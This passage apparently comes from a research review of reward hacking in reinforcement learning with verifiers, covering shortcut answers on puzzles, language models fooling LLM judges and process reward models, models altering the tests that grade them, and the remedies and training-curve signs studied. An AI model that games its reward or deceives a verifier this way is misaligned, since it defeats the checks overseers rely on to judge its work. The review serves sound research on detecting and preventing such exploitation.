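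A stricter checker renames all the trains and cars before it tests the answer, so a rule about red cars still passes but a list of names fails. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers. When the label checker supplied the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

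This is a single comparison on one kind of puzzle, but the same behavior appears in released models. GPT-5-nano used such a shortcut 184 times on the 250 hardest tasks, while models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR never did. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, so the openly documented Olmo family provides a more informative comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never used the shortcut in 1,000 tasks, and Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used it in 13. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks, where genuine solutions are rare.

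### A more accurate judge that was easier to deceive

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a hybrid checker. Math-Verify's rules checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model reviewed only the answers they rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded attempts at 1,000 training problems to approximate the oracle reward. In the table, precision and recall refer to the reviewing model's verdicts on answers the rules rejected, and accuracy is the average over six benchmarks at the best checkpoint.

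| Reviewer of rejected answers | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training | Training and oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% | stayed close |
| General model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | stayed close |
| Same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | separated near iteration 450 |

Fine-tuning made the reviewer better on both measures but less suitable for training. Near iteration 450, the training reward jumped, and the oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to give answers that had no mathematical content but that the reviewer accepted. Applying the rules first does not prevent this, because such an answer fails the rules and then goes to the reviewer.

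xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did not have this problem. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. When they tested verifiers on deliberately deceptive answers, the most successful type deceived one reasoning verifier 77.9% of the time, while no type in their main comparison deceived xVerify-3B more than 1.1% of the time.

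The general model was also easy to fool in that test, with attack success rates of up to 25.5%, but the policy never exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues think their policy was too weak to find the weakness. A run without reward hacking therefore does not show that the same verifier would be safe with a stronger policy.

The problem extends beyond one laboratory's judges. Gupta and Joshi review several studies in which judges accepted answers without content or the models being trained altered the tests that graded them.

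### Process reward models as the only reward

Process reward models score each reasoning step, which makes them attractive when the final answer alone gives too little information. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) replaced the answer checker with the product of a process reward model's step scores. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
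| Answer checker | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Process reward model only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Checker, with the process reward model used only if every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The process reward model's scores rose quickly during training, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the same reward lost less than a point on both tests, and the paper does not establish why it was less affected.

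VeriGate also uses the process reward model only when every attempt fails the checker, but it gives each step its own advantage based on the scores of that step and all later ones. The third row shows that restricting when the process reward model is used prevents nearly all the damage. VeriGate's further gains are small on these two tests, and Dr. GRPO with the answer checker alone scored higher on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

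How a developer combines the step scores affects how soon hacking begins. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training collapsed almost immediately when the reward was the sum of the scores, perhaps because extra reasoning steps can raise a sum. With an approximation of the minimum score, training stayed stable for over 200 training steps, but the policy began to exploit the reward at step 270. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues saw training collapse after about 30 iterations with a process reward model trained on human labels. Collapses still occurred with a version they trained without labels, but they were less frequent and less severe.

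### Which remedies have worked in training

The most direct remedy is to use a trusted verifier some of the time. Egashira and colleagues found that when every tenth step used the exact checker, runs that would have plateaued still improved, but with a delay. Preventing a collapse required using the exact checker on every second step, which may be impractical. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every attempt and produced no updates, so the policy learned only from the steps with the exact checker.

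Moya and colleagues use trusted verdicts more economically. They audit some of the accepted answers and estimate h, the gradient that makes the wrong ones among them more likely. They then add a correction to the usual reward gradient g:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets the strength. Subtracting the part of h that lies along g means that, for small steps, the correction does not change how fast acceptance rises. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any fall in accepted errors caused by the correction must then come with an equal rise in correct answers.

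The test of this correction used a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence, and a checker that tested only the last two digits. After training with ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were. The task is artificial, and the model had first been fine-tuned on a mixture in which 30% of the examples contained the error, so the audits had many errors to find.

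Trusted answers for some of the problems can also help. *Stop Summation* combined 800 problems with known answers and 7,200 without, which reduced hacking and raised the average score from 49.3 to 53.3.

A hybrid checker mainly fixes false negatives. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%, but the gain appeared only with a reviewer that the policy did not learn to exploit. VeriGate's restriction is safer because the policy cannot gain from the process reward model on any prompt where at least one attempt is correct.

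Structural checks, such as renaming the trains, have the clearest result because they entirely removed the incentive to use the shortcut. To design one, the developer has to know what the shortcut is and change the problem in a way that breaks it but leaves real solutions valid. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running many unusual inputs through the verifier before training to find defects that a model could exploit. The benefit for the trained model is still unproven.

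Some policies learn to hack before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models were first fine-tuned on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Removing the solutions that failed a correct checker eliminated this inherited hacking. This filtering would not stop a policy from discovering a flaw in the verifier by itself, as two of eight models did without the initial fine-tuning.

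Developers can also retrain a judge on the answers it wrongly accepted. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other answers that the retrained judge wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies in their review tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

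### How to recognise the failure in a training curve

The training reward alone is not enough to tell whether a policy is hacking the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, attempts, rewards and gradients would look the same whether all accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. Detecting the wrong ones requires a source of information outside the verifier, such as a stricter checker or a person who reads a sample of accepted answers. The most useful plot shows an oracle reward next to the training reward.

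| Training reward | Oracle reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises with it | The policy is learning the task |
| Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Random errors or false negatives |
| Approaches its maximum | Levels off far below | Exploited errors, plateau |
| Rises, sometimes suddenly | Falls | Exploited errors, collapse |

A growing gap between reward and task performance is stronger evidence that a model is exploiting the verifier than a large gap is, because weak unit tests can inflate the reward by a steady amount without the policy learning to exploit them, as in Zhang's experiments. The last pattern also appears without any verifier, when the reward is based on the group's majority answer.

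A developer can use other signs to decide when to look more closely. In the collapse that Gadetsky and colleagues describe, responses suddenly became much shorter and the policy moved rapidly away from the reference model. A second scorer not used in training can also help. On hard problems, the policy that Agrawal and colleagues trained only on a process reward model averaged 0.51 from that model and 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two models, but both policies solved under 2% of the problems, so agreement between scorers does not prove that the answers are correct.

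A short run can end before the failure appears. In the experiments above, it appeared anywhere between the first few steps and iteration 450. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy's early attempts to hack failed and became less common before later ones succeeded.

The oracle can also be wrong if it is another language model. In one study in the same review, policies trained with reasoning judges produced answers that even the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality scored too highly. An exact program avoids this problem, but where none exists, people need to read some of the highest-scoring answers.
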